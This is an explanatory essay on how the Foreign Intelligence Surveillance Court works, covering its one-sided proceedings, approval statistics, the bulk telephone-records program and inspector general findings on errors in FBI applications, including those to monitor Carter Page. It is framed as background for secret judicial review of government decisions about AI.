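# Lessons of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for secret adjudication of AI matters

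## How the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court works

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a federal court in Washington, D.C., that decides in secret whether the US government may conduct surveillance for foreign intelligence, usually after hearing only from the government. Congress created it in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which governs such surveillance inside the United States. Government agencies now also make decisions about artificial intelligence using evidence the public cannot see because it is classified, is a company's trade secret or would help an attacker. A judge reviewing such a decision has to weigh the evidence without disclosing it. The surveillance court is the main American example of judges doing this routinely, so its record is relevant to whether a similar court, or lawyers with security clearances in ordinary courts, could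 check agencies' decisions about AI.

### Why Congress created the court

Before 1978, US agencies ran surveillance programs with little or no oversight and collected a great deal of information about American citizens, according to the law professor Laura Donohue's study of the court's case law (2021). In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled in the Keith case that the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches) requires the government to get a judge's approval before conducting surveillance for domestic security. The ruling did not settle whether the same requirement applied to foreign intelligence. A Senate investigation, the Church Committee, later detailed allegations that the executive branch had abused its power to wiretap in the name of national security. The Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Court of Review, 1978-present* traces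 the 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to both the committee's report and the Keith ruling.

President Carter's attorney general, Griffin Bell, argued that Americans trusted judges and would have more confidence in intelligence gathering if judges took part. The drafters modeled the new court on criminal law, where a judge considers an investigator's wiretap request in private and without the suspect. Some in Congress asked whether the court should also hear an opponent. Bell thought it should not. According to *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Simon Chin, 2021), he reasoned that the executive branch had internal safeguards, that surveillance often had to begin quickly, and that officials would tell the judge less if they feared an opposing lawyer might leak the information.

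Congress chose to have the surveillance court work ex parte and in camera. In an ex parte proceeding, the judge hears only one side, while the other is absent and often unaware of the proceeding. A judge who examines material in camera does so in private. Most of what the court reads is also classified, which means that the government allows only people with a security clearance to see it because its release could harm national security.

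At first the court dealt only with electronic surveillance, such as wiretaps. In the mid-1990s Congress added covert physical searches, and in 1998 it added devices that record whom a person calls, along with requests for certain business records.

### Judges and appeals

The Chief Justice of the United States chooses the court's eleven judges from sitting federal trial judges, whom a president nominated and the Senate confirmed. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires that they come from at least seven of the regional federal circuits and that at least three live within twenty miles of the District of Columbia, so that someone is available for emergencies. Judges serve a single term of up to seven years. The terms are staggered, and one to three judges leave in a typical year. The court began with seven judges, and Congress raised the number to eleven in 2001.

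The court's judges serve part-time. Each week one judge is on duty in Washington and handles most of what the court receives, then returns to an ordinary caseload at home. The court also employs its own lawyers, called legal advisers.

A judge who denies an application must give written reasons, and the government may not take the same application to another judge of the court, unless all the judges sit together to hear it. The government can appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which has three judges. The Chief Justice picks them from the federal trial and appeals courts, also for up to seven years. If the government loses there, it can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Since 2015 the surveillance court has also had to send a question of law to the Court of Review when it finds that the question needs a uniform answer or that review would serve the interests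 of justice.

This route is for appealing denials. When a judge grants an application, the government has no reason to appeal, and the target is not there to do so. The Court of Review had no case until 2002.

### One application, from agent to judge

When FBI agents suspect someone living in the United States of working secretly for a foreign intelligence service and want to read that person's email, an agent assembles the facts for an application to the court. The FBI's Woods procedures require the bureau to keep a file of documents supporting each factual statement in the application.

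The agent's material goes to a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence, who prepares the application. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) lists them, its contents include:

- the target's identity, if known, or a description of the target
- a sworn statement of the facts behind the government's suspicion
- the information that the government seeks and the types of communication it wants to monitor
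- the length of time that the surveillance will last
- "minimization" procedures, which limit what agencies may collect, keep and share about Americans

The facts must establish probable cause, a reasonable basis for belief that falls well short of proof, on two points. The first is that the target is a "foreign power", which covers foreign governments and international terrorist groups, or an agent of one. The second is that the target is using, or is about to use, the account or device the government wants to monitor. The Attorney General must approve the application before the government files the final version.

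Except in emergencies, the government must submit a draft application to the court at least seven days before it wants a ruling. Court staff do not reveal the coming week's duty judge until the close of business on the preceding Friday, after that week's drafts have been submitted. The government therefore cannot time a request to reach a judge it prefers.

A legal adviser checks the draft against the statute. Reggie Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in a letter that the court's lawyers spoke to the government every day over secure telephone lines to ask about the facts and the law. He added that they met the government's lawyers in person when an application involved something unusual, such as a new surveillance technique. The adviser then writes an analysis for the judge that points out any weaknesses. The statute requires this analysis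 if the target is a "U.S. person" (broadly, a citizen or permanent resident). It must cover the strength of the evidence and any material flaws, and recommend whether the judge should approve, deny or modify the request.

The judge reads the draft and the analysis and forms a provisional view. The judge may be ready to approve the application as it stands, or may want more facts, a shorter period of surveillance or a hearing. The judge may also appoint an amicus (*amicus curiae*, "friend of the court"), a security-cleared outside lawyer or expert who advises the court and has no client. At a hearing, the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application appears with a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance. The court's legal adviser and staff from the clerk's office also attend.

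Court staff tell the government how the judge is inclined to rule. The government can then supply more information, narrow its request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. Published approval rates therefore depend on whether they count changes made at the draft stage. The Attorney General's annual figures have generally covered only final applications, and press reports used them to put the approval rate above 99 percent. The office that administers the federal courts includes drafts in its count. By that count, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the court received 637 applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2023 and 2024, denied 29 of the orders in whole or in part, and substantially modified another 135, which together is about a quarter. Walton reported a similar figure for three months of 2013, when 24.4 percent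 of matters changed in substance after the court stepped in.

If the judge approves the final application, the order sets the limits of the surveillance. A companion order usually requires a telephone or internet company to help and to keep the surveillance secret. The judge can add conditions, such as regular reports. The government must notify the court as soon as it discovers that anyone has exceeded the order. The court keeps the adviser's analysis and the judge's notes so that the judge on duty when the government requests a renewal can see what concerned the last judge.

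### Yearly approval of program rules under Section 702

For its first two decades, the court did little besides grant or refuse individual requests of this kind. Donohue counts more than 14,000 orders and one public opinion between 1978 and 2001. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration set up a program called STELLARWIND, outside FISA, to intercept certain telephone and internet communications. From 2004, the Justice Department tried to bring parts of the program under the statute, but Congress had written FISA for surveillance of particular targets, and it suited the program poorly. In 2008, Congress added Section 702, which changed the court's role.

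Section 702 allowed the government to target foreigners it reasonably believed to be abroad and collect their communications inside the United States with the help of American companies. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submitted a certification and a set of rules to the court: targeting procedures for choosing whom to monitor, minimization procedures, and, in later years, querying procedures for searching what the agencies had collected. A judge decided whether the rules complied with the statute and the Fourth Amendment. If they did, the agencies could apply them for up to a year, selecting targets without a judge's approval of each one. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the agencies monitored hundreds of thousands of foreigners annually under this authority.

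In an individual application, the judge mostly considers facts about one person, such as whether a particular engineer is passing documents to a foreign government. In a Section 702 review, the judge had to decide whether a set of rules was lawful and whether agencies had been following them, and the ruling applied to everyone whose messages the program might pick up.

The procedure was also slower. The government typically sent a draft about a month before the final version, several legal advisers worked on the submission, and the presiding judge could assign it to a judge outside the weekly rota. A judge who found a defect ordered the government either to correct it within 30 days or to stop or not begin the surveillance. The judge had to give written reasons for approving or refusing a program, whereas the statute requires reasons on an individual application only when the judge denies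 it. The court says it has found Section 702 submissions deficient three times, and that every submission it has decided since 2015 involved a substantive change.

### Why targets almost never learn of an order

Judges approve ordinary search warrants and criminal wiretaps ex parte too, because telling people that the government is about to monitor them would defeat the purpose. In Senate testimony that Chin quotes, Judge James Carr, who sat on the surveillance court from 2002 to 2008, explained that the difference lies in what the target can do afterward. People whose homes the police search under an ordinary warrant know about the search. They can contest it if prosecutors charge them, and even without charges they can try to recover their property or sue. The target of a FISA order can hardly ever do any of this.

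Most orders do not lead to a prosecution, and in those cases the target is not told of the surveillance. If prosecutors bring charges and intend to use evidence "obtained or derived" from the surveillance, the law requires them to notify the defendant. Chin writes that the government has historically read this duty narrowly, and that prosecutors can sometimes avoid it by building the case on other evidence. In 2013 *The New York Times* revealed that the Justice Department had not been giving defendants the notice it had assured the Supreme Court it would give. The department changed its policy, and Donohue found that more defendants were learning of FISA evidence against them.

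Even a defendant who receives notice has little basis for challenging the surveillance. The trial judge reviews the application in camera and may show parts of it to the defense only where that is "necessary to make an accurate determination" of whether the surveillance was lawful. Judges have consistently decided that disclosure is unnecessary. According to Chin, as of 2021 the government had never had to hand over the documents behind an application. Judge Ilana Rovner pointed out in *United States v. Daoud*, a federal appeals case, that the difficulty is circular. To get a hearing on whether an application contained false statements, defendants must first make a preliminary showing that it did, which they cannot do without reading it. The judge can read it but knows only the government's version of the facts.

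Companies are better placed to challenge surveillance directives, because they know what the government has told them to do. Yahoo refused to comply with directives in 2007 and lost before both the surveillance court and the Court of Review in 2008. In 2022 another company, whose name remains secret, challenged a directive under Section 702 and won. The surveillance court held that the company's service fell outside the statute's definition of a communications provider, and the Court of Review agreed in 2023.

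### Timeline

- 1978: Congress passed FISA and created the surveillance court and the Court of Review.
- 2002: The Court of Review met for the first time, to hear the government's first appeal. Its decision helped to bring down the wall inside the Justice Department between intelligence work and criminal investigation.
- 2008: Congress added Section 702.
- 2013: Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, disclosed that the court had approved the bulk collection of telephone records.
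- 2015: The USA FREEDOM Act set up a standing panel of amici and required the government to review the court's significant opinions for release.
- 2019: The Justice Department's inspector general reported serious errors in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.
- 2024: Congress renewed Section 702 with some changes to procedure. Applicants must now certify that their facts are accurate and disclose information that may favor the target, as EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, an overview by a privacy advocacy group, explains.
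- 2026: Section 702 lapsed on June 12, and Congress had not renewed it when Guariglia (2026), in *EFF to Congress*, described the push to do so on November 20. Surveillance under it may continue until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, because the court had approved another year of it on March 17.

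## What is lost when only the government is heard

A judge who hears only from the government may not learn of a fact or a legal argument that the government did not mention. Defenders of the surveillance court's one-sided hearings make four claims, all at least partly true, that do not resolve this problem. They say that the practice is not unusual, because judges issue ordinary search warrants after hearing only from the police, and that notifying the targets would give them a chance to change phones or destroy evidence. They also say that the judges and their staff lawyers question the government in an opponent's place, and that the government changes or drops many applications before a judge rules on them, which suggests that the questioning works.

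### The comparison with ordinary warrants

Judges decide on ordinary warrants without hearing from the suspect, and the usual justification is that a defendant can later ask the trial judge to exclude the evidence. For wiretaps, federal law also generally requires the authorities to notify the people named in the order within 90 days of the wiretap's end, even if no prosecution follows. In its report for 2025, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 1,735 criminal wiretaps authorized by state and federal judges.

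FISA targets rarely get the same chance. In its annual letter to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that the court's electronic surveillance orders targeted between 500 and 999 people in 2025. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the government gave notice that it intended to use certain FISA information in six criminal cases in 2025 and two in 2024. A notice can concern surveillance from an earlier year, so the figures do not yield an exact rate, but the great majority of targets clearly never reach a courtroom where they could object.

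Later challenges to ordinary warrants seldom succeed either, so in practice the first judge's decision usually stands. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) cites an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, in which defendants tried to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5 percent of cases and succeeded in 0.69 percent. The rate may be low partly because most searches were lawful. But courts also admit evidence from a defective warrant if the officers relied on it in good faith, so a defendant can be right about the warrant and still lose.

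De Figueiredo and colleagues studied how carefully judges make that first decision, using 33,465 applications that police filed through Utah's electronic warrant system between March 2017 and January 2020. The system recorded when the judge opened and answered each application. Judges approved 93 percent of applications on first submission and 98 percent eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one warrant in ten took a minute or less. After allowing for length, repeated standard wording and simple types of warrant, the researchers concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the warrants they approved. They also read a random sample and found that some approved warrants were unconstitutionally vague, while others rested on uncorroborated evidence or contained important errors that the judge had missed.

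The study covers one state, and its timestamps show how long each review took, which is only a rough guide to quality. KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) reported that members of Utah's judiciary disputed the conclusions. Even so, approval rates for judges in the same district sometimes differed by 15 or 20 percentage points. Those judges probably see similar applications, so a gap that large suggests that the result depended partly on which judge reviewed the application.

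De Figueiredo and colleagues link weak review to the one-sided procedure, in which nobody points out the flaws in an application. Judges deal with the same officers repeatedly and may come to trust them, or may worry about damaging the relationship. Judges also rarely learn whether a search found what the officer expected, so they have little chance to correct their sense of probable cause. The same problems exist at the surveillance court, where every application comes from a single department. But repeated dealings can also encourage honesty, since a department that misleads a judge risks closer scrutiny of everything it files afterward.

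The surveillance court's judges have advantages that the Utah judges lacked, including a week with the draft and a staff lawyer's written analysis. The Utah figures are therefore little evidence of how carefully the surveillance court's judges read. But they do weaken the argument that a one-sided hearing must be sound because ordinary warrants work the same way.

### How much secrecy the surveillance needs

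The danger of warning a suspected spy is a good reason to keep the target out of the hearing and uninformed while the surveillance continues, but it is a weaker reason for never telling the target. Criminal wiretap law deals with the same problem by delaying notice, and a judge can postpone it further for good cause. Intelligence agencies can fairly reply that their investigations last longer than most criminal ones, and that telling one target could reveal to a foreign government how much the United States knows. Those concerns would justify long delays in many cases, but they are less persuasive for someone whom the FBI monitored by mistake and cleared years ago.

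A lawyer with a security clearance who never speaks to the target could argue against an application without losing the element of surprise. Congress followed this idea in 2015 when it made outside lawyers available to the court. The case for excluding such a lawyer rests on the concerns Attorney General Bell raised in the 1970s, about delay and officials telling the judge less, rather than the need for surprise.

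The argument for secrecy also applies less to questions of law than to questions of fact. Nobody can fully argue whether a particular engineer is passing documents to a foreign government unless they discuss the engineer. But two lawyers could often argue, without naming a target, whether a statute permits a certain type of surveillance.

### What questions from judges can catch

James Boasberg, a federal judge who served on the surveillance court from 2014 to 2021 and ended his term as its presiding judge, defended it at a privacy conference in Washington in March 2026. He said the big criticism when he joined was that the court was a "rubber stamp," which he called untrue. According to MLex (2026), a legal news service, he said judges looked carefully at applications and required changes to about 20 percent of them before approval. For example, they would ask how the government knew that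 the target, and not the target's wife, would be using a computer, or that a contact had not been innocent.

The courts' annual figures support his claim about the rate of changes. The table covers applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts published the 2024 figures, and the U.S. Department of Justice included the office's 2025 figures in its letter to Congress.

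| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Modified | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
| Denied in part | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |
| Total decided | 307 | 257 |

In these figures, a modification means a substantive change to the government's proposed order. The judge might shorten the surveillance, require an extra report, tighten the rules on handling Americans' information, or change the description of a target or an account. Approving some targets and refusing others counts as a partial denial. If the government abandons a draft after hearing that the judge would not approve it, the office counts that as a full denial. It does not count cases in which the government only added facts to its application at the judge's request, so the table leaves out some of the effect of the judges' questions.

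The Justice Department's count for 2025, which leaves out changes made at the draft stage, is very different. It lists 254 applications, 250 of which asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all 250 and modified eight of the proposed orders.

If partial approvals count as approvals, the surveillance court approved about 99 percent of what it received in 2025, and Utah's judges approved 98 percent. But the surveillance court granted only 61 percent of the orders as the government had proposed them, while Utah's judges approved 93 percent of applications on first review. Although the categories do not correspond exactly, two very different kinds of review can clearly produce similar approval rates.

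Even detailed approval statistics cannot show whether the judges approved the right applications. Suppose a judge approves 98 out of 100. All 98 may have deserved approval because the government's lawyers discarded the weak cases beforehand, or only 80 may have deserved it and the judge missed the problems in the other 18. The only way to tell which happened is to compare a sample of approved applications with the files behind them, as the Justice Department's inspector general did after the surveillance of Carter Page.

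A rising rate of modifications is just as hard to interpret. The share of modified orders grew by about half between 2024 and 2025. The judges may have become stricter, the government's drafts may have got worse, or the government may have started making more unusual requests. The published totals fit all three explanations.

Boasberg's sample questions are sensible, but each begins with something the judge has read in the application. A judge who reads that a target met a foreign official can ask the government whether the meeting was innocent. If the FBI's file contains an innocent explanation that the application omits, and the official who answers does not know about it or does not mention it, the judge has no other way to learn of it, though the target could often supply it immediately.

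Routine approvals also leave little for anyone outside the court to examine, since, as Boasberg acknowledged, the judge signs them without writing an opinion.

### The 2002 appeal

In May 2002 the surveillance court refused to accept in full new Justice Department rules that would have let criminal prosecutors help direct intelligence surveillance. The government appealed for the first time. Chin describes the hearing that September, when twelve senior government lawyers appeared before the three judges of the Court of Review in a secure room at the Justice Department. Staff from two Senate committees came to watch, but officials turned them away.

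Solicitor General Ted Olson, the government's lawyer before the Supreme Court, presented the appeal. No one was there to argue that the surveillance court had been right. "This is a strange proceeding because it is not adversarial," Judge Ralph Guy said. He added that someone reading the transcript might think the adversary, if there was one, was the surveillance court itself.

News of the appeal had spread, and the Court of Review accepted two written briefs from outsiders, one on behalf of criminal defense lawyers, but did not let the outsiders speak at the hearing. In November it ruled for the government. In an ordinary appeal, a lawyer for the side that won in the lower court would have defended that decision and answered the judges' questions, and could then have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Here the case ended because the government had won and was the only party.

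The episode is evidence that the court's judges can resist the government on an important question. It also shows a weakness in relying on judges to do an opposing party's job, because they cannot appear on appeal to defend their own rulings.

At the original hearing, a surveillance court judge reads the government's application and then has to think of objections to it. Judges in many European courts are in a similar position, because they study a file on the case and then do most of the questioning of witnesses. Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, points out that such a judge forms a theory early and may then be more receptive to information that fits it.

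### Experiments on hearing two sides

In the early 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their colleagues tested whether hearing from two sides makes people less likely to follow their first expectations. They asked college students to judge an invented case about a bar fight and decide whether a man who had used force against his attacker had acted in lawful self-defense. Beforehand, the experimenters led half of the students to expect that he was guilty by reading them similar cases, most of which had ended in a finding that the defendant acted unlawfully.

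All the students then heard the same fifty short statements of fact, half favoring the defendant and half against him. In one version, a "prosecutor" read out the damaging facts and a "defense" lawyer read out the helpful ones. In the other, a single person read out all fifty.

The number of presenters made no statistically significant difference for students without the planted expectation. Students who expected guilt were more likely to find the man guilty when one person presented everything. The gap was widest partway through, among those who had so far heard only the damaging facts. To explain this, Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed Thibaut and Walker's later book about the research, suggested that listeners may discount what an open partisan tells them and may be less critical of a single presenter they take to be balanced.

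Damaska doubted that the experiment had much to do with finding the truth. The students made a legal judgment from statements they were apparently supposed to accept as true, which is closer to listening to closing arguments than to hearing witnesses or weighing documents. The case also had no correct answer, so the students who followed their expectation of guilt might have been right. Diamond and Zeisel objected that college students are a narrow group and that the experimenters had exaggerated the contrast between real legal systems. In European courts, lawyers for both sides take part and can question witnesses after the judge has finished.

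The experiment has a more basic limitation when applied to the surveillance court, because both groups of students heard all twenty-five facts in the defendant's favor. It measured the effect of who presents the facts, whereas the main worry about a one-sided hearing is that some facts will be missing. If anything, the result understates the harm that the lack of an opponent could do. The finding applies most directly to a judge who already expects applications to be sound, an easy expectation to form after approving hundreds of them.

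A second experiment by the same group addresses the problem of missing facts more directly. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 first-year law students to play lawyers in a similar case. The students bought facts from the experimenter with points they were trying to save, then chose which to pass on to the judge. Some were told to win for a client, and others to help the judge reach a fair decision.

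The partisans searched harder than the neutral lawyers only when the evidence was against them. When just a quarter of the available facts favored their side, they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral lawyers. In a surveillance application, the evidence the judge sees is nearly always against the target. The experiment therefore suggests that a lawyer for the target, who is missing from the proceeding, would search hardest.

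The experimenters then combined the students' presentations in pairs to see what a judge would receive:

- Two neutral lawyers passed on roughly the same balance of facts that they had found.
- With one partisan and one neutral lawyer, the balance shifted toward the partisan's side by about ten percentage points. Evidence that was evenly split reached the judge as 60 to 40.
- Two partisans left evenly split evidence alone, but they made lopsided evidence look closer than it was. A split of 25 to 75 became about 36 to 64.

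The surveillance court could resemble either of the first two arrangements. If the government's lawyers act as partisans, the judge hears from one partisan and one neutral adviser, the court's own staff lawyer. The tilt might then be larger than ten points, because the neutral students could buy facts for themselves, while the court's adviser depends on what the government provides. If the government's lawyers fully disclose the facts that hurt their case, the hearing is more like one with two neutral lawyers, and the judge should get a fair picture of what the FBI found. Much of the case for one-sided hearings therefore depends on whether the government keeps its duty of candor.

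Adding an opponent would also have a drawback. If the government's evidence is strong and complete, an energetic lawyer on the other side will make it look weaker than it is. Lind and colleagues also worked with students and invented facts, with only five to ten pairs in each condition, so their percentages are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

### The telephone-records program

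The best-known real comparison is the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The surveillance court first approved the program in May 2006, under a law that allowed the FBI to obtain business records "relevant" to an authorized investigation. The government argued that the entire collection was relevant because analysts needed all of it to find the few calls that mattered.

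The telephone companies had a right to contest the orders, but for seven years none did, and no other opponent appeared. More than a dozen judges renewed the program more than thirty times. The court issued the first order without an opinion explaining how the law could support collection on that scale, and it did not set out its reasoning in full until August 2013, after Edward Snowden had leaked one of the orders.

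The leak also made a lawsuit possible. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a customer of the company named in the leaked order, so it could show that the government had collected its records. The government replied that Congress had meant to let only the companies challenge such orders, and that the program was lawful in any case. In May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, a federal appeals court in New York rejected both arguments, and its three judges held unanimously that the law did not authorize the program. They reasoned that records had to be relevant to a particular investigation, and the government was collecting everything in case it proved useful later. The government's reading would have let it collect almost any kind of private record in bulk. The judges did not decide whether the program also violated the Constitution.

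Judge Robert Sack agreed with the ruling and wrote separately about the surveillance court. He suggested that it might benefit significantly from having someone oppose the government at some point in its proceedings.

Hearing both sides did not always lead judges to reject the program. The trial judge in the ACLU's case heard both and ruled for the government in 2013. In June 2015, after Congress had voted to end bulk collection following a transition period, Judge Michael Mosman of the surveillance court read a brief from opponents, openly disagreed with the federal appeals court in New York that had found the program unlawful, and let it continue until the transition was over. In 2020 a federal appeals court in California also found that the program had been unlawful.

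None of the judges who heard only from the government refused to renew the program. Judges who heard opposing arguments disagreed with one another, and both appeals courts that ruled on whether the statute allowed the program found that it did not. This is not a controlled comparison, because the later judges also knew how strongly the public had reacted to the leak. But the legal question was the same in 2006 as in 2015, and a lawyer with a security clearance could have argued it at the first hearing without alerting any targets.

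## Errors in Justice Department applications and the duty of candor

In an ordinary lawsuit, a lawyer can usually leave the other side to find the facts that help its case. When only one side appears, the duty of candor requires the lawyer to tell the judge all the material facts, including those that hurt the lawyer's own case. The surveillance court's rules also require applications to contain all material facts, and the government must correct its mistakes. *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (Boasberg, 2020) held the Justice Department and the FBI to the "heightened duties" that come with one-sided proceedings.

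The duty of candor falls on lawyers, but most of the facts are in the FBI's files. The Justice Department lawyer who writes an application knows only what the case agent has passed on, so even an honest lawyer can mislead a judge by repeating an incomplete account.

### What the Woods procedures check

In November 2000, the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications from terrorism investigations. The FBI adopted the Woods procedures in April 2001 to make its agents' statements more reliable. Under the new standard, every application was to be "scrupulously accurate."

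The Justice Department's internal watchdog, its Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), later examined how well the system worked. According to DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), the main steps are:

1. The case agent finds a document to support every factual statement in the application and puts it in a "Woods file."
2. If the application relies on an informant, the agent who handles that informant, or another authorized official, confirms the description of the informant's reliability.
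3. The case agent signs a form stating that each fact is accurate and that the file supports it.
4. The agent's supervisor reviews the file and signs the form too.
5. An official at FBI headquarters verifies any facts that only headquarters can confirm.

When the government asks to renew the surveillance, the agent must recheck the old facts as well as check the new ones. Until July 2021, the headquarters official also swore to the court that the application was true. That official typically had no detailed knowledge of the case and relied on the field office's signatures.

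These steps test whether a document supports each sentence in an application, but not whether the application leaves something out. Suppose an agent writes that an engineer met a foreign official twice in March, and the file contains a surveillance log of both meetings. The statement would pass even if another FBI file showed that the engineer's employer had arranged the meetings to sell software to the official's government.

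The check is also weak for informants' claims. The file must document that the informant made the claim to the FBI, but the agent does not need a second source confirming that the claim is true.

### The four applications to monitor Carter Page

The FBI suspected Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, of helping Russia influence the 2016 election. Between October 2016 and June 2017, four different judges approved an initial application and three renewals to monitor him, allowing about eleven months of surveillance.

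DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) compared the applications with what the FBI knew when it filed them. The investigators examined more than a million documents, conducted over 170 interviews, and identified at least 17 significant errors or omissions. Seven were in the first application and recurred in all three renewals, and ten more appeared in the renewals. They also found many smaller failures to follow the Woods procedures.

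In August 2016, government lawyers decided that the FBI needed more evidence that Page was a Russian agent. On September 19, the investigators received reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's links with Russia. The investigators contacted the FBI's lawyers again the same day. The application's claim that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election rested entirely on Steele's reports, and the FBI had nothing to corroborate their allegations about Page.

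Without corroboration, the judge needed an honest account of Steele's reliability. The application said that Steele's earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings." The agent who handled Steele told DOJ OIG that most of that reporting had not been corroborated and that prosecutors had never used it in a criminal proceeding. The Woods procedures required the case agent to clear the description with the handling agent, but nobody had.

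The first application also left out several facts in Page's favor:

- Another US agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. Page had told that agency about contacts with a Russian intelligence officer that the application counted as evidence against him, and one of its employees thought he had been candid.
- Steele had called an important source for the reports a "boaster" who might embellish.
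- Page had told an FBI informant, in a recorded conversation, that he had "literally never met" Paul Manafort, the campaign manager for whom he was supposedly acting as a go-between.
- Page had denied meeting the two Russians he was supposed to have met in Moscow. The application used other remarks he made to an informant that seemed to support the FBI's theory.
- George Papadopoulos, another campaign adviser, had told an informant that nobody in the campaign was working with Russia on the release of stolen emails.

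These omissions make up five of the seven problems in the first application, and a complete Woods file would not have revealed any of them.

The renewal applications added to the earlier errors. The FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account contradicted important parts of the reports. In the last two renewals, the government mentioned the interview but told the court only that the FBI had found the source "truthful and cooperative," suggesting that the source had supported Steele's reporting. In July 2018, the Justice Department cited the same interview in a letter defending the applications to the court. The department's lawyers did not yet know about the contradictions because the FBI had not told them.

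The most serious single act concerned Page's work with the other agency. In June 2017, the FBI supervisor who was to swear to the final renewal wanted a definite answer on whether Page had ever been a source for that agency. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, asked the agency's liaison officer. The officer replied that, as far as they could recall, Page had a past or current relationship with the agency, and pointed to a document it had sent the FBI in August 2016. Clinesmith added the words "not a source" to this email before forwarding it to the supervisor, who relied on the altered version and signed. Clinesmith pleaded guilty in August 2020 to making a false statement and received a year's probation.

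The Justice Department lawyer on the case had received the liaison's unaltered email the day after it was written, and replied that there was no need to take the matter further. So inattention as well as dishonesty contributed to the failure.

The Justice Department's inspector general found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance, or that the case agents had intentionally misled anyone. The office also received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. Agents said they had overlooked information, had not thought it important, or did not remember why they had withheld it. The inspector general concluded that agents may have been deciding for themselves how much weight a fact deserved, a decision that belonged to the department's lawyers or the court.

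The inspector general did not say whether a judge with all the facts would have refused the applications. But the Justice Department later concluded that the evidence in at least two of the four was too weak to establish probable cause.

### A check of 29 other applications

There are reasons to expect similar errors in other cases, even though the Page investigation was unusual. Several senior officials read the first application, though they would not normally have done so, and the FBI expected outsiders to examine the investigation closely one day. Three hand-picked teams still made basic mistakes, so agents on routine cases might have done no better. The inspector general therefore began a wider audit in December 2019.

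The auditors visited eight of the FBI's 56 field offices and chose 29 applications to monitor Americans, all approved between October 2014 and September 2019. These were fewer than 1 percent of the 3,399 such applications the FBI made in those five years. The auditors picked a mix of terrorism and espionage cases rather than a random sample, so their results don't give an error rate for all applications.

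The auditors took each statement of fact and looked for its support in the Woods file. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, reported the first results in his role as inspector general:

- The FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of the 29 applications, and in three of those cases it did not know whether one had ever existed.
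- All 25 of the remaining applications contained apparent errors or facts that the file did not properly support. The average was about 20 problems per application. One had about 65, and another had fewer than five.
- About half of the applications used informants, and many of those lacked the required confirmation of the informant's reliability.
- Some agents said that when they renewed surveillance they checked only the new facts, which broke the FBI's rules.

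The FBI already had evidence of such problems. Every year, FBI and Justice Department lawyers rechecked a small number of approved applications. Horowitz looked at 34 of their reports, covering 42 applications from the same eight offices. The lawyers had found about 390 problems in 39 of those applications, even though field offices knew in advance which ones would be reviewed and had time to find missing documents. Nobody at FBI headquarters had used the reports to look for patterns.

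The full audit, in September 2021, also counted missing files. The FBI had searched for the Woods files behind more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020, and DOJ OIG found that at least 183 were missing or incomplete. That is under 3 percent, compared with four out of 29 in the auditors' sample. The sample's rate may have been high by chance, but 183 is also a minimum, which the auditors compiled from hundreds of inconsistent field office reports.

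### Why the same files produced such different counts

In April 2020, Boasberg ordered the government to assess to what extent the 29 applications contained material errors and whether any of those errors invalidated the court's approval. FBI lawyers in the eight field offices then rechecked all 29, looking for support in the case files and other FBI records as well as in the Woods files. Justice Department lawyers decided what to report as an error and which errors were material.

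| What was counted in the 29 applications | Number |
|---|---|
| Statements with inadequate support in the Woods file, for which the FBI later found support elsewhere | 209 |
| Statements that were inaccurate or unsupported, and omissions | 209 |
| Errors that the Justice Department judged material | 4 |
| Errors that it thought undermined probable cause | 0 |

The first two figures happen to be the same, but they count different problems. Together they total more than 400 failures to follow the Woods procedures.

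Under FBI policy, a fact is material if it is relevant to the outcome of the judge's decision on probable cause. Justice Department lawyers ask whether a mistake could have influenced that decision and then, separately, whether the application still established probable cause despite it. An application can therefore contain a material error and still be valid in the department's view.

The auditors did not judge whether errors were material. They checked whether agents had followed a procedure, while the department checked whether the court had approved surveillance it should have refused. If an agent wrote something true but left the supporting document out of the Woods file, the auditors recorded a failure and the department had no error to report.

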